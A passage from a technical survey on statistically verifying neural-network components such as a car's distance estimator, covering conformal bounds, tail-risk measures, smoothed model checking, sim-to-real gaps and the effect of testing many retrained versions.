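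In a case study of a neural network that keeps a car in its lane, they labelled the entire parameter space safe for a requirement limiting the car's heading error. For a requirement that the car settle near the centre line, they labelled 77.2% safe and 22.0% unsafe, and left 0.8% undecided. For an F-16 that automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground, they labelled 96% unsafe, but the labels matched a dense grid of simulations less well than in their other cases. They suspect the surrogate fitted the many negative margins well but the scattered positive ones badly.

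Qin and colleagues conclude that at least 95% of runs pass in any region labelled safe, but the 95% is an average over calibration sets, and a particular set can give less. With 50 calibration runs, the interval around the prediction contains less than 95% of future margins about 28% of the time. The range for a whole region is wider, which makes a shortfall less likely, but the method calibrates hundreds of regions, and some probably still fall short. Using the largest of 90 errors as d would give 99% confidence that the interval for a single region contains at least 95% of future margins.

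A more basic problem is that their study of an artificial pancreas used too few runs for its stated guarantee to hold. It used 10 runs per region, which left five errors for calibration, but the formula requires the sixth smallest error. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration runs. Even so, the unsafe share in one case, 54.5%, was close to the 52.5% from a dense grid.

### Measures of tail risk

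A quantile bound doesn't show how bad the runs beyond the quantile are. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures from finance to describe these runs. It reverses the sign of the margin, so positive numbers are violations. The value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the number that 90% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst 10%.

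The experiment used six neural controllers that steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway using a laser sensor. Each controller drove 50,000 simulated runs with each of three sensor models. One was the ideal sensor used in training, another lost five of its 21 rays in each run, and the third was a neural network trained on real sensor data. The table gives 95% confidence bounds, in metres, for four of the controllers.

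| Controller | Value-at-risk, ideal sensor | Value-at-risk, lost rays | Conditional value-at-risk, lost rays | Value-at-risk, learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

Controller 1 did best of the six with the ideal sensor, where 90% of its runs kept at least 9 centimetres more than the required distance from the walls, but it did worst with the learned sensor. Controller 4 had the lowest value-at-risk with lost rays, but its worst runs were much worse than you would expect from that value. Its conditional value-at-risk better predicted its performance with the learned sensor. Conditional value-at-risk also better predicted how all six controllers would rank with the learned sensor, although six is a small sample.

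Cleaveland and colleagues also tested four controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. If the vehicle leaves the required range of distances from the pipeline, it must return within a set time. In a detailed physics simulator, one controller had a value-at-risk of −6.0 and a conditional value-at-risk of +8.8. At least 90% of its runs appeared to pass by a wide margin, but the worst 10% appeared to fail badly on average.

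These simulator figures come from 300 runs, too few for a 95% bound on value-at-risk by the paper's formula. The formula replaces the 90th percentile with a higher one to allow for sampling error, and 300 runs would require the 106th percentile, which does not exist. The −6.0 must therefore be a plain estimate or come from another method. Sorting the margins would have given such a bound, since the worst margin in 29 runs bounds the 90th percentile with 95% confidence.

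Conditional value-at-risk here is the average margin over the worst 10% of runs, so bounding it requires a known worst possible margin. With 300 runs, the formula assigns that margin to about 7% of all runs, which is most of the 10%. If the +8.8 is such a bound, it may depend more on the assumed worst case than on the observed runs.

Qin and colleagues compared both risk measures with their conformal intervals. The methods disagreed about the safety of at most 2.5% of regions with at least 100 runs per region, and up to 28% with 50 runs. Qin and colleagues estimated the risk measures directly from the samples, without confidence bounds, so agreement doesn't show that either method is right.

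### Bounds while the system is running

More recent work uses conformal prediction to bound the margin of a run that is still in progress. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a model predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes the margin of the predicted run. The method measures how much such predictions overestimated the margin in earlier runs and subtracts a high quantile of the overestimate from the predicted margin. The result is a lower bound on the true margin that holds with a chosen probability.

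*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the lowest margin over all trajectories in a prediction set. If this margin is negative, a safety override takes over from the learned controller. *pacSTL* (2025) instead computes bounds on the margin from sets of states that the system will reach with a stated probability. It estimates these sets from data.

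*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) calibrates a bound for a power-grid controller on complete closed-loop scenarios, so the bound holds throughout a new scenario with the chosen probability. As with the distance estimator's 200 frames, a separate bound for each moment would not cover a whole run.

Ordinary conformal prediction requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The 2025 runtime method relaxes this by using a higher quantile, which keeps the guarantee valid as long as the two distributions differ by no more than an amount the engineer specifies. The engineer can't tell from the calibration runs alone whether that amount is large enough for conditions on the road.

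## Mapping the satisfaction probability across operating conditions

A single satisfaction probability can hide conditions in which a component regularly fails. Suppose the engineer divides visibility and speed into ten bands each, which gives 100 cells, and 1% of the test runs fall into each cell. The distance estimator fails in 0.2% of runs in 99 of the cells. It fails in 40% of runs in the remaining cell, where visibility is lowest and the car is fastest. The overall failure rate is about 0.6%, so the estimator still meets its 99% requirement.

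A map shows the satisfaction probability for each combination of operating conditions, called a cell. The engineer can use it to restrict the estimator to the 99 good cells or to collect more training pictures from the bad one. She can also recalculate the overall probability when the mix of conditions changes, as she did when she reweighted the day and night runs.

### A grid with a bound in each cell

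A simple way to make the map is to test each cell separately. If the engineer wants 99% confidence that all 100 bounds are correct, she can divide the permitted 1% chance of error equally, which gives each cell 0.01%. Each cell then needs 917 runs without a failure under the zero-failure formula, since 0.99⁹¹⁷ is just under 0.0001. The whole map takes 91,700 runs, or about 255 hours of simulated driving, compared with 459 runs for a single overall bound.

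If every cell passes, the failure rate is at most 1% for any mix of the cells, as long as the situations within each cell keep the same distribution. But an estimator that fails in 0.1% of runs in every cell has a 40% chance of completing a cell's 917 runs without a failure, so about 60 of the 100 cells would remain unconfirmed even though they meet the 1% limit. Allowing a few failures per cell solves this but takes more runs.

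The number of runs needed also rises steeply with the number of conditions. Dividing each of five conditions into ten bands gives 100,000 cells. Each cell needs 1,604 clean runs, so the total is about 160 million.

### Grid maps of a neural driver

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced "deep statistical model checking" in 2020 and extended their study in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022). They tested neural networks on Racetrack, a benchmark based on a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a grid and must reach the goal without touching a wall. At each step, the network chooses one of nine accelerations, but there is a 20% chance that the road is too slippery for the choice to take effect.

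The statistical model checker MODES treated the network as a black box, passing it the car's state at each step and applying the acceleration it returned. For every starting cell, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of reaching the goal, or of crashing, to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so a map with hundreds of cells may contain some errors larger than 0.01.

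The maps showed problems that the average reward, the usual measure of training progress, did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly and the network became better overall at reaching the goal, but its chance of success in one area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line learned nothing useful about the upper half because it happened to find the lower route first and never explored the upper one. Training from random positions fixed this.

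Gros and colleagues also tested a network on a road where half of the accelerations failed. The network did much worse than the best possible driver, except near the goal. They calculated the best possible result with an exact model checker, so they knew that the poor results were due to the network and not just the slippery road.

Finer grids, with up to almost 150 million states, needed hardly any more runs per starting cell, but they had more starting cells, and the scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing time. Half-trained networks often took the most computation to test because their success probabilities were far from both 0 and 1.

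Racetrack is much simpler than the braking example. The network receives the car's exact position and velocity, and Gros and colleagues leave networks that process camera images to future work.

### Sharing evidence between neighbouring conditions

A grid test assesses each cell using only the runs from that cell. But if the estimator passes 500 runs at a visibility of 200 metres, it probably also does well at 210 metres. Smoothed model checking, which Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti introduced in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014), uses this similarity between nearby conditions to estimate the whole map from far fewer runs.

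The method describes the map with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at nearby points are similar. Let x be a combination of conditions and g(x) an unknown function that can take any value. The satisfaction probability is

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x)))

which always lies between 0 and 1. In a common version, the correlation between the values of g at two points a distance r apart is e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a chosen length scale. If ℓ is 50 metres of visibility, points 25 metres apart have a correlation of 0.88, and points 150 metres apart have a correlation of about 0.01.

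To find where the estimator meets its requirement, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. She simulates some runs on a coarse grid and records whether each one passes.
2. She fits the Gaussian process to these results, which gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for g at every x, including conditions she has not simulated.
3. She calculates the probability that each x meets the requirement. Since p = 0.99 corresponds to g = ln 99, or 4.595, this is Φ((μ(x) − 4.595)/s(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
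4. She simulates the condition for which this probability is closest to 50%, refits the model and repeats.

Suppose the model gives μ = 6 and s = 0.5 in clear weather, μ = 4.9 and s = 1 in haze, and μ = 3 and s = 0.4 in mist. The probability of meeting the requirement is 99.8% in clear weather, 62% in haze and almost zero in mist. The next run is therefore in haze, even though failures are more common in mist.

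Piho and Hillston (2021) applied smoothed model checking to a simulated epidemic among 100 people in *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking*. They varied the infection and recovery rates and estimated the probability that the infection lasts for 100 time units and dies out within the next 20. Their reference map used 2,000 runs at each of 400 settings, or 800,000 in total. A smoothed map made from only 1,440 runs closely resembled it.

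Fitting the model also takes time, which grows with the cube of the number of observations. In a comparison on 400 settings, smoothing cut the simulation time by a factor of 37 but the total time by only about half. An approximation that summarises the data with 100 representative points reduced the total to about a tenth. *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022) develops another approximation to reduce the fitting time.

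Excluding settings where the property almost never held, the maps in this comparison had average errors of 4 to 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show broadly how the satisfaction probability varies across settings, but not to distinguish 99% from 97%.

### Choosing the next condition

A rule for choosing the next condition is called an acquisition rule, and the best one depends on what the map is for. Piho and Hillston wanted a map that was accurate everywhere, so they tried choosing conditions where the prediction was most uncertain or where it changed most steeply. Both rules gave an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for conditions chosen at random. The largest error fell more, from 21 points with random choice to 16 with the uncertainty rule and 14 with the steepness rule.

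Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, fitted a Gaussian process to robustness values instead of pass-or-fail results. They assumed that robustness follows a normal distribution with the same variance at every setting, so that one run per setting could be enough. Their rule places the next run at the setting where it should most reduce the uncertainty in that setting's predicted satisfaction probability. They compared this rule with three others, which chose the setting with mean robustness closest to zero, the setting with the most uncertain mean robustness, or a random setting.

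In the first case study, an adaptive controller had to follow a reference path despite two unknown parameters. After 450 runs, the proposed sampling rule produced a map with an average error 29% lower than the closest-to-zero rule, 31% lower than the most-uncertain rule and 35% lower than random choice. For an autopilot in turbulence, the proposed rule was only slightly better than the closest-to-zero rule. The turbulence had little effect on the margins, so the satisfaction probability changed only where the mean margin was near zero. An earlier paper on systems without noise, *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2017), reports improvements of up to 50%.

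These rules favour settings where the satisfaction probability is near 50%, because it changes fastest there. The engineer cares about the 99% boundary, so she would have to target settings near that boundary instead. Under the bell-curve assumption, it lies where the mean margin is 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimate an overall failure probability by choosing three new conditions in each round, each by a different rule: one where the model is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one drawn at random from the predicted failures. The first two rules initially favour conditions that are common in operation. To see how much each rule contributes, they tried different combinations on an artificial problem with two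 separate failure regions, using 90 runs each time.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Relative error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The boundary rule alone can keep refining the edge of one failure region and miss the other. Exploring uncertain conditions accounts for most of the accuracy. The other two rules mainly find more failures, and the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% is small for an average over five repetitions.

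On two of three artificial problems, the full method had an error below 1% after 999 runs, compared with 17% to 58% when Moss and colleagues fitted the same model to random or evenly spread points. On the third problem, a plain grid also had an error of 0.3%.

Savings on real robots have been smaller. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, mapped how well a robot arm handled objects as they varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They compared the maps with results from 2,331 physical trials on three tasks. With a budget of 100 trials, active selection typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) also accounts for the cost of each trial.

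Two other recent methods use similar models to look for failures, but their results shouldn't be compared with these savings because they don't measure how accurately the methods map p. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) found up to twice as many failures as the alternative methods they tested. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a search that can stop once it has found an example of every known type of critical case.

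### When the map is not smooth

The cell-by-cell bounds hold however abruptly p changes from one cell to the next. A Gaussian process lacks that guarantee because its predictions between the simulated points depend on p being smooth. The original paper on smoothed model checking proves that p is smooth for a class of Markov chains whose transition rates vary smoothly with the parameters, but no such theorem covers a neural network in a driving simulator. Piho and Hillston caution that the usual correlation formula suits very smooth functions, and that even the maps of Markov chains may not be that smooth. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) explains that if a system chooses the best policy for each setting, the map can also consist of separate pieces that meet where the best policy changes.

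For the distance estimator, p at a given visibility is an average over many vehicles, roads and backgrounds, so it can be smoother than the network itself. But if the camera switches to a longer exposure below a certain light level, the failure rate might jump from 0.2% to 5%. A smooth model turns this jump into a slope and underestimates the failure rate just below the switch. Narrow failure regions are worse because runs on both sides may all pass, for example when low sun blinds the camera only within one degree of a particular angle. The model then predicts success in between with high confidence, and the acquisition rule selects no more runs there.

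Assumptions about the margins can fail too. Suppose the estimator passes 97% of runs by about 1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and is 10 metres off in the other 3%. A sample of 30 runs has a 40% chance of including none of the large errors. A bell curve fitted to such a sample would put the failure probability below one in a million.

The model's uncertainty is still useful for ranking predictions. When Quindlen and colleagues removed the 5% of settings with the most uncertain predictions in their first case study, the average error of the rest fell by 12% to 22%. But they advise against treating their uncertainty formula as a strict error bound, because it is only an approximation.

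As with a search for failures, the engineer can't average actively chosen runs to get an overall p. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images (57%), but its estimated failure probability in operation was 0.58%, about a hundredth of that.

The 0.58% comes from predicting the result at every point of a fine grid and weighting each point by how common it is in operation. This corrects for the choice of runs but not for errors in the model, and the network's true failure probability is unknown. At that rate, 999 random runs would produce only about six failures on average. Six failures would give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%, which is wide but doesn't depend on smoothness. If the engineer draws each condition at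 random with a known probability instead of picking the highest-scoring one, she can also use importance sampling to correct for the selection.

### Confirming regions with fresh runs

The engineer can avoid relying on smoothness by using the map only to propose regions and testing each region with new random runs. She might exclude the conditions where the model predicts too many failures and divide the rest into four regions. For 99% confidence in all four bounds together, each region then needs 597 runs without a failure, or 2,388 in total. Not counting the runs used to make the map, this is less than 3% of the 91,700 runs for the full grid.

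These bounds hold even if the map is wrong, because the new runs are independent of it. A poor map only makes the regions more likely to fail their tests. However, each bound applies only to the average over its region. If a region consists of 25 equally common cells, the estimator could fail in 20% of runs in one cell and never in the others, and the region's failure rate would be only 0.8%. The map makes such a cell less likely to go unnoticed, but the final test does not rule it out.

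In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) also separated building a map from testing it. They trained neural networks to predict whether a system would reach an unsafe state from a given starting state. Unsafe starts were rare, so whenever they found one, they added more training samples near it. For testing, they drew new starts uniformly from the whole state space, and the best networks were right for 99.82% to 100% of them. They also measured accuracy in each region to find where the predictions were reliable.

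In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) included the confirmation step in training. They began with a small region of starting states, trained a controller on it and tested the controller on newly drawn scenarios. They added any scenarios it failed to the training set and tried again, then enlarged the region once it passed. The final region for a pole balanced on a cart was about 6 times as large as one that conventional control theory could certify, and for a quadrotor, 224 times as large.

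Repeated attempts need the same kind of correction as repeated looks at the data. For example, the engineer can give half of the permitted error to the first attempt, a quarter to the second and so on. When a region fails and she redraws its border, the new region needs new runs, because she used the old results to choose the new border.

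## From the simulator to the real component

A confidence bound from simulated runs covers only sampling error, not the simulation gap, the difference between a component's behaviour in the simulator and in the world. If the simulated and real satisfaction probabilities may differ by up to 0.02, the distance estimator's lower bound of 0.990 from 459 clean runs drops to 0.990 − 0.020 = 0.970 on the road.

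More simulated runs don't reduce the gap. Even if the engineer knew that the estimator never fails in simulation, the bound on the road would be 0.98, so no number of simulated runs can establish her 99% requirement.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) state in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that their bounds on a robot's failure probability assume the simulator exactly represents the real dynamics. They also derive wider bounds that allow the simulator to differ from reality by a limited amount, which the user has to supply. Many papers are less explicit. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical parts. The papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks.

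### Where a figure for the gap could come from

The engineer could measure the gap by driving situations for real and simulating the same ones. If the real and simulated verdicts agree in all 228 matched pairs, she can be 99% confident that they disagree in at most 2% of situations, since 0.98²²⁸ ≈ 0.01. The two satisfaction probabilities then differ by at most 0.02.

However, if all 228 real runs passed, they would show p ≥ 0.98 without any simulation, which is better than the 0.970 above. Measuring the gap this way is therefore useful only if the same gap applies to something she hasn't tested on the road, such as a later version of the network. That is another assumption, and it may fail because retraining can change which details of a picture the network relies on.

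Some formal methods bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but the step from that simulator to the real world remains an assumption. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) calculates such a bound with "simulation-gap functions", and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random noise.

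### Why a simulated network behaves differently

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared a simulated car with a real one and listed four possible sources of difference: the starting position, the physics, the sensor input and the timing of the software. The simulated images given to the distance estimator may not show glare or dirt on the lens, and a simplified tyre model may stop the car too soon on a wet road. If the real computer takes a tenth of a second longer to process a picture, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 2 metres before it brakes. Simulated drivers may also be more predictable than real ones, even if the mix of scenarios is right.

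A network can also use details that people don't notice. Game engines often switch to a more detailed model of a vehicle when it comes within a fixed distance of the camera. A network trained on such pictures could learn to judge distance from this switch, which would make it more accurate in the simulator than on the road. A network trained on photographs can instead do worse in the simulator, for example if it misjudges simulated cars because their paint is too smooth.

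Simulated and real runs can have the same pass rate but fail under different conditions. Suppose the estimator fails in 1% of simulated runs, all in fog, and in 1% of real runs, all in low sun. The two failure probabilities are equal for this mix of weather, but they can diverge if the mix changes.

### Faults that break the statistics

Some simulation faults invalidate even the claim about the simulator. Suppose 100 machines each simulate five runs but all start from the same random seed. The log contains 500 clean runs but only five different situations. It therefore supports a bound of about 40%, not the 99% that 500 independent clean runs would support. Counting the distinct situations in the log reveals this mistake.

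Dropping unfinished runs is another common fault. Suppose 60 of 10,000 runs violate the contract and another 100 exceed the time limit. Without those 100, the failure rate is 0.61%, but if they all count as failures, it is 1.6%. Unfinished runs are unlikely to be typical, because crowded scenes take longer to simulate and a car that stops for no reason may never complete its route. The engineer can rerun the same situations with a longer limit, but replacing them with new ones has the same effect as dropping the runs.

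Repeating a run may not reproduce it. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, yet five simulations with identical settings gave different paths. They concluded that the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. If the variation is independent from run to run, it acts as one more random input and does not invalidate the statistics. But if an overloaded machine delivers pictures late in all of its runs, those runs are not independent. Failures are also harder to diagnose when they can't be replayed exactly.

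Wrong simulator settings do not always show up in the results. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) used a program to check nine settings before accepting any simulated trials. The program rejected six complete sets of trials in which the camera was at the wrong height, an error that could not be seen in the scores.

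### Matched tests on a track

Fremont and colleagues built a detailed simulation of a test site in California. They ran the open-source driving software Apollo in the simulation and in a real car. In each test, the car turned right while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and then continued. The centres of the car and the dummy had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven cases and drove them 23 times on the track.

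| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the unsafe runs was a collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The simulator was therefore good at finding dangerous situations, but it was much worse at predicting distances. In the one case it wrongly classed as safe, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. Across five track runs of another case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

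We can't get a figure such as 0.02 from these results, because Fremont and colleagues picked the cases by hand and repeated them. Even if the 15 runs of "safe" cases had been independent random draws, with one failure we could conclude with 99% confidence only that the pass probability is at least about 63%.

Fremont and colleagues also repeated four of the track tests in simulation, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in space or time. If this distance has a known limit, a requirement that holds by a large enough margin in simulation also holds in reality. The paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, but none of the seven cases had passed by more than 3.45 metres in simulation. They concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees by itself.

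Track tests also take a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day to do about 25 runs. At that rate, 459 runs would take more than nine working days for a single intersection.

### Recordings and robot comparisons

Recorded drives can show whether a simulated failure also occurs with real pictures. Suppose the distance estimator fails in simulation when a lorry brakes ahead of the car. The engineer describes this situation in a Scenic program, searches labelled recordings for it, and runs the estimator on the pictures she finds. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) count a recording as a match if the program could generate its first scene and allows the road users' behaviour from then on. Their search algorithm was more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders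 of magnitude faster.

A match shows that the situation can occur, but not how often, because the definition of a match doesn't use the program's probabilities. A match also tests the component only on fixed pictures, not in the closed loop. If the search finds nothing, the recordings don't cover the situation.

Recent robotics studies compare average scores instead of single failures. Verma and colleagues ran two control policies on five tasks, with 20 trials of each combination on a real two-armed robot and 20 in each of two simulations. One simulation used a standard open-source recipe, and the other used their own method, with measured object sizes and estimated weights and friction. The standard simulation's average scores differed from the real robot's by a mean of 17.5 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for theirs. Part of the gap may come from errors that aren't visible in images.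 In the standard simulation, for example, the physics engine treated a hollow-looking bowl as solid.

The company that makes the better simulation employs Verma and colleagues and paid for the trials, although an outside evaluator ran and graded the real ones. Even the smaller error of 7 points is far larger than the distance estimator's 1% allowance. Verma and colleagues also report correlations with the real scores of 0.90 and 0.51, but ten combinations were too few to establish that the correlations differ. Even a high correlation wouldn't validate a pass rate, since a simulator that always scores 10 points too high correlates perfectly with the real scores.

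*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, notes that most results for agents that write robot code come from simulation alone. It recommends stating how many matched real trials exist, if any.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

A few real runs give only a weak guarantee on their own. If 50 runs all succeed, the probability p that a run succeeds is at least 0.912 at 99% confidence, since 0.912⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01. Several methods therefore use simulation to draw stronger conclusions from the real runs.

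The method of control variates uses simulation to correct for an unlucky choice of real situations. Suppose the engineer measures the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead in 100 real runs. She simulates the same 100 situations and 2,000 others. If the simulated distances are shorter in the 100 than in the 2,000, the real runs were probably harder than average, so she adjusts the real average upwards. With n matched pairs of real results Fᵢ and simulated results Gᵢ, and k further simulated results G′ⱼ, the estimate is

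(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With the best β, the variance is 1 − ρ²k/(k + n) times that of the real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the smallest distance between a self-driving car and other vehicles at intersections. The simulator reconstructs recorded drives, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. Using 138 matched episodes and 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real episodes. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the gain was negligible. Training a network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 matched tests, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

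For pass-or-fail results, the simulator must reproduce the particular runs that fail. If the estimator fails in 1% of real runs and 1% of simulated runs, and half of the real failures also occur in the matching simulated runs, the correlation ρ is about 0.5 and the variance falls by at most a quarter.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a related method, prediction-powered inference. They average all the simulated results and add the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched pairs. If 97% of all simulated runs pass, and the component passes 194 of 200 matched situations in simulation but only 188 on the road, the correction is −3 points and the estimate is 94%. They then calculate an interval that is valid for any number of runs.

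One test of the method used a robot arm that picked up various objects. With 60 matched trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved over 25% of the real trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72 in this test. In another test, where it was about −0.05, simulation gave no benefit. The objects in the extra simulations came from an online collection instead of the set used in the real trials, so the method's assumption that all the objects come from a single distribution held only approximately.

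*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) builds a confidence sequence without matched pairs, by betting on real results. A collection of simulators is used only to choose the bets. A poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. In experiments, the method's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, or 32% narrower with at most 30 real runs.

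The methods depend on different conditions.

| Method | What must hold for the bound to be valid |
|---|---|
| Simulation with an allowance for the gap (Vincent and colleagues) | The real gap is no larger than the allowance |
| Control variates (Luo and colleagues) | All situations are independent draws from the deployment distribution, and there are enough pairs to estimate the variance well |
| Prediction-powered inference (Badithela and colleagues) | All situations are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the real ones are a random subset, and scores have known limits |
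| Simulator-guided betting (Chen and Weng) | The real runs are independent draws from the deployment distribution, scores have known limits, and each bet precedes its result |

Control variates need enough pairs, which is a serious weakness when failures are rare. Badithela and colleagues point out that the estimated variance can be too low in a small sample. If every real and simulated run passes, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does.

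None of the last three methods can make up for a shortage of real runs when a component almost never fails. Suppose the estimator always passes in simulation but passes only 92% of real runs. Fifty real runs would all pass about 1.5% of the time, so a method that claimed a bound above 0.92 from such results would be wrong more often than its 99% confidence level allows. Without an assumption about the gap between simulation and reality, 50 clean real runs support a bound of at most 0.912, and a bound of 0.99 requires at least 459 clean real runs. In sequential testing, a simple confidence sequence needs 1,161 clean runs, and good simulators could still bring that number closer to 459.

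### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate the probability that a guarantee from one environment carries over to another. Their method has three steps:

1. They divide the system's states into tiles and record the perception network's errors in each tile. From these they calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each size of error. The intervals and the known controller and physics form an interval Markov decision process, a model whose probabilities can lie anywhere within given ranges.
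2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that these ranges allow.
3. They record errors in the new environment and update a uniform prior. The posterior gives the probability that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals.

For the distance estimator, the first environment could be the simulator and the second the road. Peper and colleagues used simulated environments for both.

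Their main example was the mountain car, which, like the car that Zarei and colleagues tested, has to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy pictures. With 1,008 tiles and 100 pictures per tile, they proved that from two starting states, the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. Both starting states were easy. In one, the car was already moving at top speed and was about four steps from the goal. They checked the model on 50 new episodes with the same level of noise, so this didn't test a change of environment.

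Peper and colleagues did test such changes on a simpler task, in which an agent moves towards a point whose position it can only estimate. The probability of fitting the model was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and 0.0000 in ten changed ones. However, these changes were large enough to cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not clearly classify them.

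Those probabilities also don't establish the guarantee, because its proof requires every tile to fit at once. Each probability is a median over all tiles, so up to half of the tiles may fit less well. Even if each of the mountain car's 1,008 tiles independently had a 99.9% probability of fitting, the probability that all of them fit would be only about 36%. The intervals in the first step have a similar problem, because the calculation divides the permitted error among the error sizes within a tile but not among the tiles.

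The median is still useful as a warning. If it fell to zero on pictures from the road, the engineer would know that the perception model from the simulator doesn't describe the real camera. But a high value would not show that the safety bound holds on the road.

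## Testing again after retuning or retraining

Developers usually test many versions of a component before one passes, which weakens the statistical guarantee for the version that passes. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the distance estimator, each of which satisfies its contract in just under 98.5% of runs. The developer tests each version on 200 runs and, if a version satisfies the contract in all 200, reports with 95% confidence that its satisfaction probability is at least 98.5%. Each version passes with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, or just under 5%, which is within the error rate that 95% confidence allows. But the probability that at least one of the twenty passes is about 63%, since 1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 0.63.

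If he submits only that version, its 200 clean runs look exactly like the result of a single test. The 63% figure applies if the versions' results are independent. If he tests all twenty on the same situations and they fail in the same ones, the probability stays near 5%. For real versions, the probability is somewhere between 5% and 63%.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated repeated testing with candidates that were all slightly worse than allowed. When they tested 100 independent candidates, each at a 5% error level, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

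### What changed between the tests

The right procedure depends on what the engineer changed. If she only wants more runs of the unchanged component, she needs to have chosen a sequential test or a confidence sequence before the first run.

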